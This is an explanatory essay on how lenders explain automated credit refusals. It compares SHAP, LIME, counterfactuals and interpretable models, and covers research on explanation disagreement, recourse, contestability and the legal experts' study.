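- S is any group of features that does not include i. The sign Σ adds up the results for all such groups, including the empty one.
- f(S) is the score one would expect, on average, from knowing only the applicant's values for the features in S.
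- f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) is the change in the expected score on learning feature i as well.
- The fraction is the share of all possible orders of learning the features in which exactly the group S comes before i. An exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when someone learns that feature's value, taken over every order in which they could learn the applicant's details. On the scorecard, the order makes no difference if the features vary independently, so the Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

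| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Average of all applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 2 | 30 | 45 | −30 |
| Available credit used (per cent) | −1.5 | 60 | 30 | −45 |
| Missed payments | −40 | 1 | 0.5 | −20 |
| Total | | | | −95 |

The applicant's score of 530 is 95 points below the average of 625. These shares match the shortfalls a US lender would find by comparing the applicant with all applicants, which is one of the two lawful ways to rank principal reasons.

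The order matters when features act together. Suppose a learned model takes off an extra 30 points from anyone who has missed a payment and also uses more than half of their credit. The applicant then scores 500, while the reference applicant, who has an income of 50 thousand, credit use of 30 per cent and no missed payments, scores 655. In half of the six possible orders, the missed payment comes after the high credit use, so the extra 30 points count towards the missed payment. In the other half, they count towards credit use. Each feature therefore gets 15 of the 30 points on average, and the shares are −40 for income, −60 for credit use and −55 for the missed payment.

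The figures add up to the difference of 155, but the applicant cannot tell from the −55 how much correcting the record would raise the score. If the missed payment belonged to another customer, removing it would also remove the whole extra deduction, and the score would rise by 70 points.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The shares must add up to the actual result, a missing feature must get no share, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added, because three features form 8 groups but 23 form more than 8 million. Software therefore usually estimates the shares.

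Many of these estimates also assume that features vary independently. The software then combines the applicant's income with other people's credit use and payment records, so the model may be scoring hypothetical applicants unlike any real borrower.

### When explanations disagree

A lender that tries several explanation methods on one refusal may get a different list of reasons from each. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a result, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

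The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model and data. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, than on COMPAS data with seven features. It was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Explanations may therefore be least consistent for the models that are hardest to understand without them.

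In a further survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A lender that cannot resolve such conflicts cannot tell whether its refusal letters state the true reasons.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would give applicants more consistent explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. For this reason, Katakam (2026) objects in *AGOP-IxG* to using agreement as a test of quality. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, instead created synthetic data in which only five or six of 20 features affected the outcome, and trained neural networks on it.

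When the true relationship was linear, SHAP gave 16 per cent of its total attribution to irrelevant features and LIME gave 17 per cent. When the features acted together, the figures rose to 50 and 63 per cent. Some of this attribution may be faithful to the networks, which fitted their training data perfectly and so may have learned to use irrelevant features. Katakam was also promoting a new method, which did better than both but still gave 40 per cent to irrelevant features when the features acted together.

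No method was clearly best on real data about 30,000 credit card customers. Katakam removed the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy, which was similar for all five methods. This suggests that all five can find the features that matter across a portfolio, but it does not show which explanation to believe for one customer.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, viewed SHAP more favourably. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties that they think the Act requires. LIME got 1 for stability and 2 for picking out the features that really matter, while SHAP got 4 and 5. The ratings are the researchers' comparative judgements, based on earlier literature. SHAP's 5 is for exact Shapley values, which a lender with hundreds of features usually cannot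 calculate.

### What an attribution cannot establish

With the scorecard, an applicant whose SHAP share for income is −30 would be right to conclude that earning more would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this conclusion does not follow for more flexible models, including ordinary neural networks.

Their proof covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. In a complete method, the features' shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. In a linear method, if the features act separately, each feature's share depends on that feature alone.

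A SHAP value doesn't show how an applicant's score would change if their income changed. For example, two learned models might both give 60 points for an income of 30 thousand, while applicants get 90 points for income on average. If the points for income don't depend on the other features, SHAP attributes −30 points to income in both models. In the first model, each extra thousand of income adds 2 points. In the second, each extra thousand takes off 1 point between 25 and 35 thousand and adds points elsewhere. A pay rise of 5 thousand would therefore add 10 points in the first model and take off 5 in the second.

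Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour one might want to distinguish. Without further knowledge of the model, someone who relies on the attribution has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. Models like the second one could be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature would raise or lower the result. SHAP did about as well as guessing. LIME and other methods that focus on the area around one case sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but not on images.

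Lenders can avoid part of the problem by forcing a model to be monotonic, so that more income never lowers the score. This constraint guarantees the direction of the effect, but SHAP still does not show how much a pay rise would help the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. If the lender enters credit use of 26 per cent and the score passes the threshold, the lender has a counterfactual explanation and does not need the attribution.

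*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. For example, a lender could attribute part of a credit decision to "card debt" as a whole instead of dividing that part among the amount owed, the credit limit and the percentage used. The applicant would get a less detailed reason, but one more likely to be right.

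### Hiding discrimination from an explanation

A model can also be designed to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) took models that decided purely by race or gender and disguised them so that a harmless feature would appear to matter most. The table gives the results for cases they set aside for testing.

| Dataset | The model decided by | LIME ranked a harmless feature first | SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first |
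|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 6,172 US defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime: 1,994 US communities | Racial composition | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The models that fooled LIME made exactly the same decisions as the discriminatory originals. Fooling SHAP was harder, and the disguised credit model matched the original's decisions for only 80 per cent of applicants.

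Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They also combined LIME and SHAP into one method, which was harder for the disguised models to fool than either alone. But they tested it only on models designed to fool LIME or SHAP, and a model designed to fool the combination might succeed. They did not test whether the combined method explains ordinary models equally well.

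The experiment is strong evidence that an explanation showing no discrimination does not rule it out, though it is not evidence that lenders disguise their models. The disguise also affects only the explanation. The credit model decided by gender alone, so comparing approval rates for women and men would have exposed it at once. New York's investigators made comparisons of this kind in the Apple Card case.

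### A lender's choice among honest explanations

A lender can influence an explanation without cheating. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the person explaining and the person asking have opposed interests. Developers who use LIME to find faults in their own classifier are in a cooperative context, while a refused applicant who suspects discrimination is in an adversarial one, because the lender benefits from an explanation that is hard to challenge.

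The lender can choose between LIME and SHAP, and can also choose the size of LIME's neighbourhood and the group with which SHAP compares the applicant. A lender that expected complaints about its use of credit limits could compare the applicant with people who narrowly passed, which would make the missed payment the main reason without the lender stating anything false.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations cannot serve the law's purposes in such disputes. They argue that checking the explanations would not help much, because an examiner without access to the model can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with access would do better to test the decisions directly.

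This is a good argument about regulators, but applicants cannot test the model themselves and still need an explanation they can read. In EU disputes over trade secrecy, an authority or court can at least compare the explanation with the model. An authority could also remove much of the lender's choice in how to explain a decision by prescribing one method and one comparison group, although a prescribed method can still produce explanations that are unfaithful to the model.

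Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, goes further and argues that such explanations cannot help applicants contest decisions at all. Someone who challenges the output of LIME or SHAP challenges an approximation that a different system produced, and the lender can answer that its model works differently. This objection applies to disputes about how the model decides, but it has less force when the data are wrong. If SHAP assigns −20 to a missed payment that was someone else's, the applicant can have the record corrected even if the −20 is inaccurate.

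### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and neither the applicant nor the lender knows which one.

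Opaque models also make it hard to account for facts outside the data. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could read the model could see the omission and allow for it.

Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS forms have 130 or more items, so if staff enter 1 per cent of items wrongly, more than half of the forms will contain an error. For the scorecard, which has three items, the figure would be about 3 per cent.

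People usually defend opaque models as more accurate. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they wrote that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income and payment history. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more, because it let the team find and correct problems in the data. Rudin also reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

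Even if simple models are this good, Rudin argues, a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to make money from three rules that anyone could copy. Rudin therefore wants whoever uses an opaque model to bear the burden of proof. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal to say that anyone who wants to use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives should first prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

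### The 2018 FICO challenge

Credit scoring provided a public test of Rudin's argument. In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to build accurate and explainable models from a real dataset, and it named winners from IBM, Duke University and New York University. The data covered about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a credit line secured on their homes. Each model had to use 23 features to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

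The Duke team, which included Rudin, built a model with two layers. The first layer sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history, and calculates a separate risk for each group. The second layer combines the ten risks into one. A user can open any group and see every calculation. The team also made the model monotonic where this makes sense, so that a longer credit history, for example, never raises the predicted risk.

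Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared the Duke model with others on the same data. They reported accuracy and the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to a randomly chosen borrower who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking borrowers perfectly gives 1.

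| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | Interpretable | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| IBM's rules | Interpretable | 71.1% | 0.621 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | Opaque | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | Opaque | 73.1% | 0.800 |

The opaque models had no advantage over Duke's model or logistic regression. IBM's rules were almost as accurate but much worse at ranking borrowers, so an interpretable model is not automatically a good one.

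Preparing the data made more difference than choosing the algorithm. The Duke team divided each feature into ranges, such as an average account age of less than 48 months. This raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.771 to 0.801 and that of the neural network from 0.750 to 0.800.

The result fits Rudin's argument well, but the data suited interpretable models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the Duke researchers' original challenge paper, notes that each of the 23 features already had a clear meaning and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. A lender that uses thousands of individual card purchases might find a larger difference in performance.

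The winning team scored highest in a test of how useful its explanations were to a data scientist and how quickly the data scientist could read them. This is weak evidence that a homeowner who was refused credit would understand them. A model with ten groups and dozens of ranges is also much harder to follow than the invented scorecard.

Interpretable models still need summaries, and the summaries can be clumsy. For one borrower with a predicted risk of 95.2 per cent, Chen and colleagues list the four most important factors. Two of them are average account ages of 48 months or less and 69 months or less, so the borrower would in effect get the same reason twice. Unlike with LIME and SHAP, anyone with the model can check such a list against the real calculation.

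### The 2026 comparison of 20,000 loan applications

A more recent comparison, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026), did find a gap. It used 20,000 applications to a southern European digital lender where 15.2 per cent of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression, the interpretable model, had an AUC of 0.734, and a neural network had 0.792. Given 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaults and one who repays, the neural network would rank about 58 more pairs correctly than logistic regression.

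The neural network also treated groups less equally. The approval rate for a marginalised group was 67 per cent of the rate for other applicants with logistic regression, and 58 per cent with the neural network. If the lender approved 60 per cent of the other applicants, it would approve about 40 per cent of this group with the first model and 35 per cent with the second. Neither model used sensitive characteristics as features. The logistic regression, although interpretable, was also unfair by this measure, and people could not have learned this by reading the model.

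Alcarva then corrected for the disparity during training. One corrected model had an AUC of 0.765 and a ratio of 84 per cent, above the 80 per cent threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb in employment. It ranked borrowers better than the original logistic regression and treated the groups more equally. A lender could cite this result as a reason to keep a complex model and audit its outcomes, as Taylor recommends for opaque systems in general.

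Someone who shares Rudin's view could reply that logistic regression is only one interpretable model, and perhaps not the best. On the FICO data, dividing the features into ranges raised logistic regression's AUC by 0.030, about half the 0.058 gap between Alcarva's two models. But dividing them helped the neural network even more, so it might not narrow the gap. To settle the question, someone would have to build a model like Duke's for Alcarva's data and correct it for disparities in the same way as the neural network.

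Rudin's proposed rule would make this the lender's job. A comparison with one logistic regression would not rule out another interpretable model that comes close to 0.792. The rule is less clear if the best interpretable model reached, say, 0.775, because people can disagree about whether that accuracy is "similar". The lender would argue that the less accurate model would let through more defaults and refuse more good borrowers. Some of those borrowers would lose loans, but applicants would gain reasons that they or their advisers could check.

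Rudin accepts opaque models as a research tool. A lender could train a neural network to find out how accurate a model can be, and then look for an interpretable one that comes close. Leonelli argues that institutions relying on large language models no longer have the option of an interpretable model, since nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Lenders that score tables of income and payments still have that option. They could lose part of it if they used a language model to read applicants' bank statements and added its output to the scorecard as a fourth feature. People could still add up the points, but they couldn't follow how the language model had produced that feature.

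## What a refused applicant can do with an explanation

Someone who knows why a lender refused them can try to qualify next time or contest the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes counterfactual explanations for both purposes, and to help people understand decisions. The lender doesn't have to explain how its model works, because a counterfactual concerns only the person's data and the result. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to be able to get these explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when an employee took part.

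### How software finds a counterfactual

The software looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would produce the desired score. In symbols, it solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version and f(x′) is the model's score for that version. The target y′ is 580 in the running example. The squared term penalises missing the target, λ sets the size of the penalty, and d measures the distance between the altered and the real data. The software finds the x′ with the lowest total, raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to 580.

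Someone has to decide how to compare a change in income with a change in credit use. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much people typically differ on it, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the MAD is 10 thousand for income and 20 percentage points for credit use. Raising the applicant's income from 30 to 55 thousand is then a distance of 2.5, and cutting credit use from 60 to 26⅔ per cent is a distance of 1.7, so the software would recommend cutting credit use. If the MAD for credit use were 10 points, that distance would rise to 3.3, and the software would recommend a higher income. The advice therefore depends on how much other applicants differ from one another, not on which changes this applicant is able to make.

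The formula also fails for missed payments if more than half of applicants have none. The MAD is then zero, and the lender has to choose another number by hand.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but early results included a race of 0.3. The researchers then forced race to be 0 or 1 and used the distance measure above. The software now changed only the exam score for three white students, but for two black students it changed both the exam score and their race, from black to white.

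A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the prediction. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect, because it describes only one of many changes that would have altered the result. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals cannot replace statistics in a search for bias.

### Which changes are feasible, and who pays for them

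Suppose again that the applicant owes 1,200 on cards with a combined limit of 2,000. The table shows what several changes would require.

| Change to the data | Score | What the applicant would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use of 26⅔ per cent | 580 | Pay off 667, or get the limit raised to 4,500 |
| Income of 55 thousand | 580 | Find 83 per cent more income |
| Income of 40 thousand and credit use of 40 per cent | 580 | Find a third more income and pay off 400 |
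| No missed payment | 570 | Nothing, unless the record is wrong |
| No missed payment and credit use of 53⅓ per cent | 580 | Have a wrong record corrected and pay off 133 |

A lender that reported only the closest counterfactual would tell the applicant to cut credit use. Even a list of every change that would bring approval on its own would leave out the missed payment. If that payment was someone else's, recorded on the applicant's file by mistake, the applicant would need to see a counterfactual that combines removing it with other changes. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, but the lender still has to include one that involves the missed payment.

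*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) proves that if a linear model uses a feature that people can raise or lower without limit, everyone it refuses has some way to gain approval. It also proves that if the model gives enough weight to a feature that nobody can change, and the other features have limits, some people it refuses have no way to gain approval.

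The scorecard satisfies the condition for universal recourse because it puts no ceiling on income. An applicant can make up for each missed payment by earning another 20 thousand a year, but few people can raise their income at will. Someone with three missed payments and an income of 30 thousand would score only 540 even after paying off every card. In practice, that person has no recourse without a large pay rise.

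The same advice can also cost one person far more than another. An applicant who owes 12,000 on a limit of 20,000 is also using 60 per cent of their credit and receives the same counterfactual, but would have to pay off 6,667 instead of 667. Someone with savings could do this in an afternoon. Someone without savings might take years, or might borrow from a lender that doesn't report to credit bureaus and end up worse off.

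Changing one feature may change others. If a model gives points for years in the current job, an applicant who changes jobs for better pay loses those points. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such connections can make counterfactuals less useful as advice. They leave the connections out of the calculation because causal models are hard to build and because a person checking for data errors does not need one. Leaving them out is reasonable for someone looking for errors, but less so for someone deciding whether to change jobs.

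The lender might also change its model before the applicant returns. If it raised the threshold to 600, it would again refuse an applicant who had paid off 667 to reach 580. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise approval to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. This would move the risk of a changed threshold from the applicant to the lender, which controls the threshold. The lender could protect itself by requiring that the applicant's other figures stay the same, as the counterfactual already assumes.

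### Two ways for a decision to be correct

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes contestation as the counterpart of recourse. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right, because they would probably not have repaid, and tries to become someone who would. An applicant who contests the refusal believes that they would have repaid and looks for evidence to persuade the lender.

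Freiesleben and colleagues define a correct decision in two ways:

- A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact that the lender wants to know. If y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not, the correct decision is d* = y.
- A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches the true chance of repayment for people with the applicant's features. The lender should approve if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is that chance and τ is the lowest chance it accepts.

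The lender knows neither y nor p(x). It uses a model's estimate of p(x) and the data on file, and either may be wrong.

Suppose the lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, and 80 of every 100 people with the applicant's exact figures would repay. If the lender refuses all 100, every refusal is epistemically correct, but 80 of them are normatively wrong. The applicant may well be one of those 80, even though the lender made no mistake in its reasoning.

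"Normative" here refers to the lender's own aims, which need not be morally good. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside objections to those aims, such as that the lender demands too much certainty or uses a discriminatory feature. A rule that takes 20 points off for applying after midnight could be epistemically correct on this definition. Their approach still has a practical advantage, because most disputes never reach a court and an applicant is more likely to persuade a lender by appealing to its own standards than to standards it rejects.

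### Why an explanation may reveal only a nearby error

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations cannot show that a particular decision was wrong. They used the German Credit data to train a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but a counterfactual showed that it would have approved a request for 1,382. According to LIME, too, asking for more raised the chance of approval.

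Most people would expect the opposite, and would expect two such similar requests to get the same answer. If they are right, the tree made a mistake about one of the requests, but it may have been wrong to approve 1,382 and right to refuse the other.

The same problem arises with Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts sufficient to produce the model's decision. If an applicant knows a good rule under which some people with those facts deserve approval, the conflict shows that the model decides some nearby case wrongly, but not which one. A conflict with a LIME explanation proves even less, because a model might estimate the chance of repayment wrongly and still put everyone on the correct side of the threshold.

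The German example is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues let the tree grow without limit and chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree was right 68 per cent of the time, while approving everyone would have been right for 70 per cent of the people in the data. But the logical point also holds for good models, because every threshold separates people who are almost identical. The invented lender would approve the applicant at 26 per cent credit use and refuse them at 27, and both decisions could be correct.

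An explanation can still lead an applicant to proof by showing which items on file are worth checking. Wachter and colleagues think there may be tens of thousands of items on file. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that signs of a nearby error can be a starting point, but they want lenders to provide stronger evidence. They discuss conflicting models, wrong data and neglected facts.

### When equally accurate models disagree

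Lazar wants explanations to reveal whether an equally good model would have reversed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues call such disagreement between models *predictive multiplicity*, and trace it to choices that the data do not settle, including some random ones. Suppose the invented lender's developers could have chosen this scorecard, which is equally accurate at the same threshold:

points = 600 + 3 × income in thousands − 1 × percentage of available credit used − 40 × missed payments

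The applicant would have scored 590 and received the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender needs a good reason to prefer its own model before it can justify preferring that model's output.

Here the lender may have a good reason to keep the original scorecard. The alternative scorecard gives every applicant at least as many points as the original, so it approves everyone the original approves and some others. Suppose it approves 100 more applicants, of whom 50 would repay. Both scorecards then make the same number of correct decisions, but if the lender earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 900 on each default, the extra loans would cost it 40,000. The applicant therefore needs to show not just that the alternative is equally accurate, but that it is as good by the lender's own standard, including the risk the lender accepts.

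If the models do match in that respect, the share that disagree can be used to judge how reliable the decision is. Suppose the developers train ten such models, of which six refuse the applicant and four approve. If refusal is epistemically correct, four of the ten are wrong, and if approval is correct, six are. Freiesleben and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about the applicant is at least as large as the share of models in the minority, here estimated at 40 per cent.

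A 40 per cent chance of error is a good reason to have a person review the case, but not to reverse the refusal automatically, since most of the models support it. The applicant's case would be much stronger if nine models approved and only the lender's refused. Yet the guaranteed minimum chance of error would then be 10 per cent, because it depends on the smaller share of models, whether they approve or refuse. A lender should therefore report how many models would have approved the applicant as well as the minimum chance of error. The lender would have to train extra models to do this, since an applicant could hardly train them alone.

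### When the data are wrong

Suppose the missed payment belonged to someone else and credit use was 50 per cent when the applicant applied. The original scorecard then gives 585 points, so the lender should have approved the loan and should reverse the refusal if the applicant can prove both errors. Such proof is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, because the lender could defend the refusal only by arguing that its own scorecard is unreliable, which would also cast doubt on its other decisions.

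If credit use was 60 per cent on the day of the application and has since fallen to 50, the original record was correct, and the applicant should apply again.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that people see the data the lender used and get limited "what-if" access to the model, so that they can enter other values and see the result. With this access, the applicant would find that neither correction is enough by itself, so both are worth pursuing. The CJEU suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed a score, but with what-if access the applicant would choose which data to test. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already support such access. The access needs a limit because enough answers would reveal the lender's formula.

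### When the model never saw a relevant fact

The missed payment may be real but misleading. Suppose the applicant was in hospital when it fell due, paid it a week after going home, and can prove both with a hospital letter and a bank statement. The scorecard does not take either document into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts *overruling evidence* if they would change the epistemically correct decision. If 80 per cent of all people with the applicant's figures would repay, but 93 per cent of those whose only missed payment was due to a hospital stay would, the lender should approve the loan by its own 90 per cent standard.

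Their argument relies on the principle that people should base beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that, with the best possible predictions, more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. That is true for a threshold of 50 per cent, which they use in their examples, but not for every threshold. Suppose 200 people look the same to a lender that requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, and 184 of them would repay. The lender approves everyone and makes 16 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 100 people who would all repay and 100 of whom 84 would. The lender now refuses the second group, so its mistakes rise from 16 to 84, even though its profit rises from 4,000 to 10,000.

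This does not undermine the applicant's request, because a refused person who submits a hospital letter can only gain from it. But it does mean a lender can't justify collecting more data about everyone by arguing that applicants will suffer fewer mistakes.

The lender will seldom know that the true figure is 93 per cent, because it has no model that includes hospital stays. The applicant has to argue that the letter matters, and an employee has to judge how much. A duty to read the evidence and answer it is therefore easier to defend than a duty to reverse the refusal whenever someone supplies a new fact, which would go too far. The case for a duty to read and answer is stronger if the model is not very accurate or the score is close to the threshold. This applicant's 530 points are not close. Even if the employee ignored the missed payment, the score would be 570, so the letter would have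 to count for more than the 40 points the applicant lost for that payment.

All three kinds of evidence work best if the lender wants to find out who would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many disputes are adversarial, and do not settle who should provide the evidence and mediate in those cases. A lender loses only 100 by refusing someone who would have repaid, so it may not think the case is worth an hour of an employee's time.

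### What legal experts made of four explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts in European data protection law to judge explanations of a refused loan. Nine completed a questionnaire in the role of a bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The bank in the scenario used a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, or a pair of rules stating what led to the refusal and what would have led to approval.

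The experts found the chart of the whole model the least useful, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. They disagreed about the individual SHAP charts, which some considered misleading. The counterfactuals did somewhat better. A small majority thought they would help a customer contest the refusal, but the group considered them inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One expert called them "great to make a customer happy" but found it hard to see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. Opinions on the rules ranged from unhelpful to very clear.

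State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. In two interviews, experts argued strongly for adding a justification of the decision. The experts also judged the explanations similarly whether the model had refused a customer correctly or by mistake. Several wanted to know how the model worked, whatever the outcome.

The experts were judging charts and tables designed for specialists. They asked for plain text, and a clear letter based on the same counterfactual might have done better. Only six people judged the counterfactuals, and only four judged the rules. The researchers found the experts through their own professional network and acknowledge that some questions were leading. No refused borrowers took part, so the study is better evidence of what lawyers find missing than of what applicants can use. Clearer writing would make the explanations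 easier to understand, but it would not explain why the bank may treat a feature as grounds for refusal.

### Whether applicants need a justification instead

Górski argues that this gap makes technical explanations unsuitable for consumers. The argument borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, in which they defend it. A judge has to give reasons that the parties and a higher court can examine, but needn't describe the brain activity or passing moods behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert's report can't justify the ruling merely by saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should meet a similar standard.

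A justification in this sense sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. For the applicant, it might state that the lender must assess whether borrowers can repay, that it counts missed payments because people who have missed them default more often, and that the rest of the file did not outweigh the applicant's missed payment. The applicant could dispute any of these steps. Such a justification resembles the normative explanation that Vredenburgh asks for, but adds the legal basis. Górski reads the Consumer Credit Directive as requiring something like it, because the directive covers the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Górski argues that without a justification, the right to an explanation is a "regulatory fiction", and lenders can comply with it on paper without helping anyone.

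A justification can be persuasive and still have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the lender refused an applicant because of the midnight rule, then wrote a careful letter that gave their credit use as the reason. The letter might cite the right law and contain no false statement about the applicant's finances, but the applicant would waste their effort disputing it. A higher court can overturn a ruling if the judge's stated reasons are bad, but refuting the reasons in a lender's letter won't change the score unless those reasons produced it.

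Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, but admits that the results might only be "seemingly convincing". To address this, Górski proposes adding logical rules, written by experts, for the most common kinds of credit case. Such rules could stop the language model from citing a law that does not exist, but they would not correct a SHAP value that attributed the refusal to the wrong factor.

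Górski also regards formulas and weights as useless to consumers. Many people could not use them without help, but the applicant needs at least some numbers to know that paying off 667 would be enough. A lender could put the justification in the letter and attach the calculation, so that an adviser or regulator could check that the two match.

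## Whether explanations lead people to trust the right systems

Applicants usually cannot check a lender's letter against the calculation behind it, so they have to decide whether to trust the lender. Trust is an attitude in which someone relies on the lender and could be let down. A lender is trustworthy if it judges applications competently and follows the rules even when nobody is checking. A persuasive letter can increase trust in a lender that does not deserve it. People can also distrust a lender without good reason, as some Apple Card customers may have done when the bank did not explain lawful decisions.

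Explanations improve trust if they lead people to rely more on good decisions and less on bad ones. Suppose an employee at the invented bank reviews 100 payments that a fraud model has labeled fraudulent or honest. The model is right about 80 of them, and the employee accepts or reverses each label. The table compares two kinds of explanation with no explanation.

| What the employee sees | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Right decisions |
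|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 |
| An explanation that makes every label more convincing | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| An explanation that helps to reveal mistakes | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 |

The convincing explanation adds 12 right decisions only because it leads the employee to follow a fairly good model more often. The bank would get more decisions right, 80, by using the model alone. Only the explanation that helps to reveal mistakes gives a better result than that. Asking employees how much they trust the model would not distinguish between the two explanations, because both lead them to accept more of its labels. They accept 90 with the convincing explanation and 78 with the other, up from 70 before.

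### Consent and the duty to explain

Kim and Routledge derive the right to an explanation from consent. People who apply for a credit card or join a social network agree to let a company use their data, and they should understand what they are agreeing to. With machine learning, the company often cannot tell them, because it does not yet know what its model will learn or how it will later use the data. Kim and Routledge conclude that such consent is incomplete unless people also have assurance that they can trust the company with what nobody can foresee. They argue that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards helps provide that assurance in a way nothing else does.

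On their account, trusting a company means accepting the risk that it will misuse its discretion, while being optimistic about its competence and commitment. To be committed, the company only has to be ready to answer for breaking the rules that the relationship creates. Affection or goodwill would be too much to expect from a lender. Asking for consent resembles making a promise, because it invites the other person to rely on the company.

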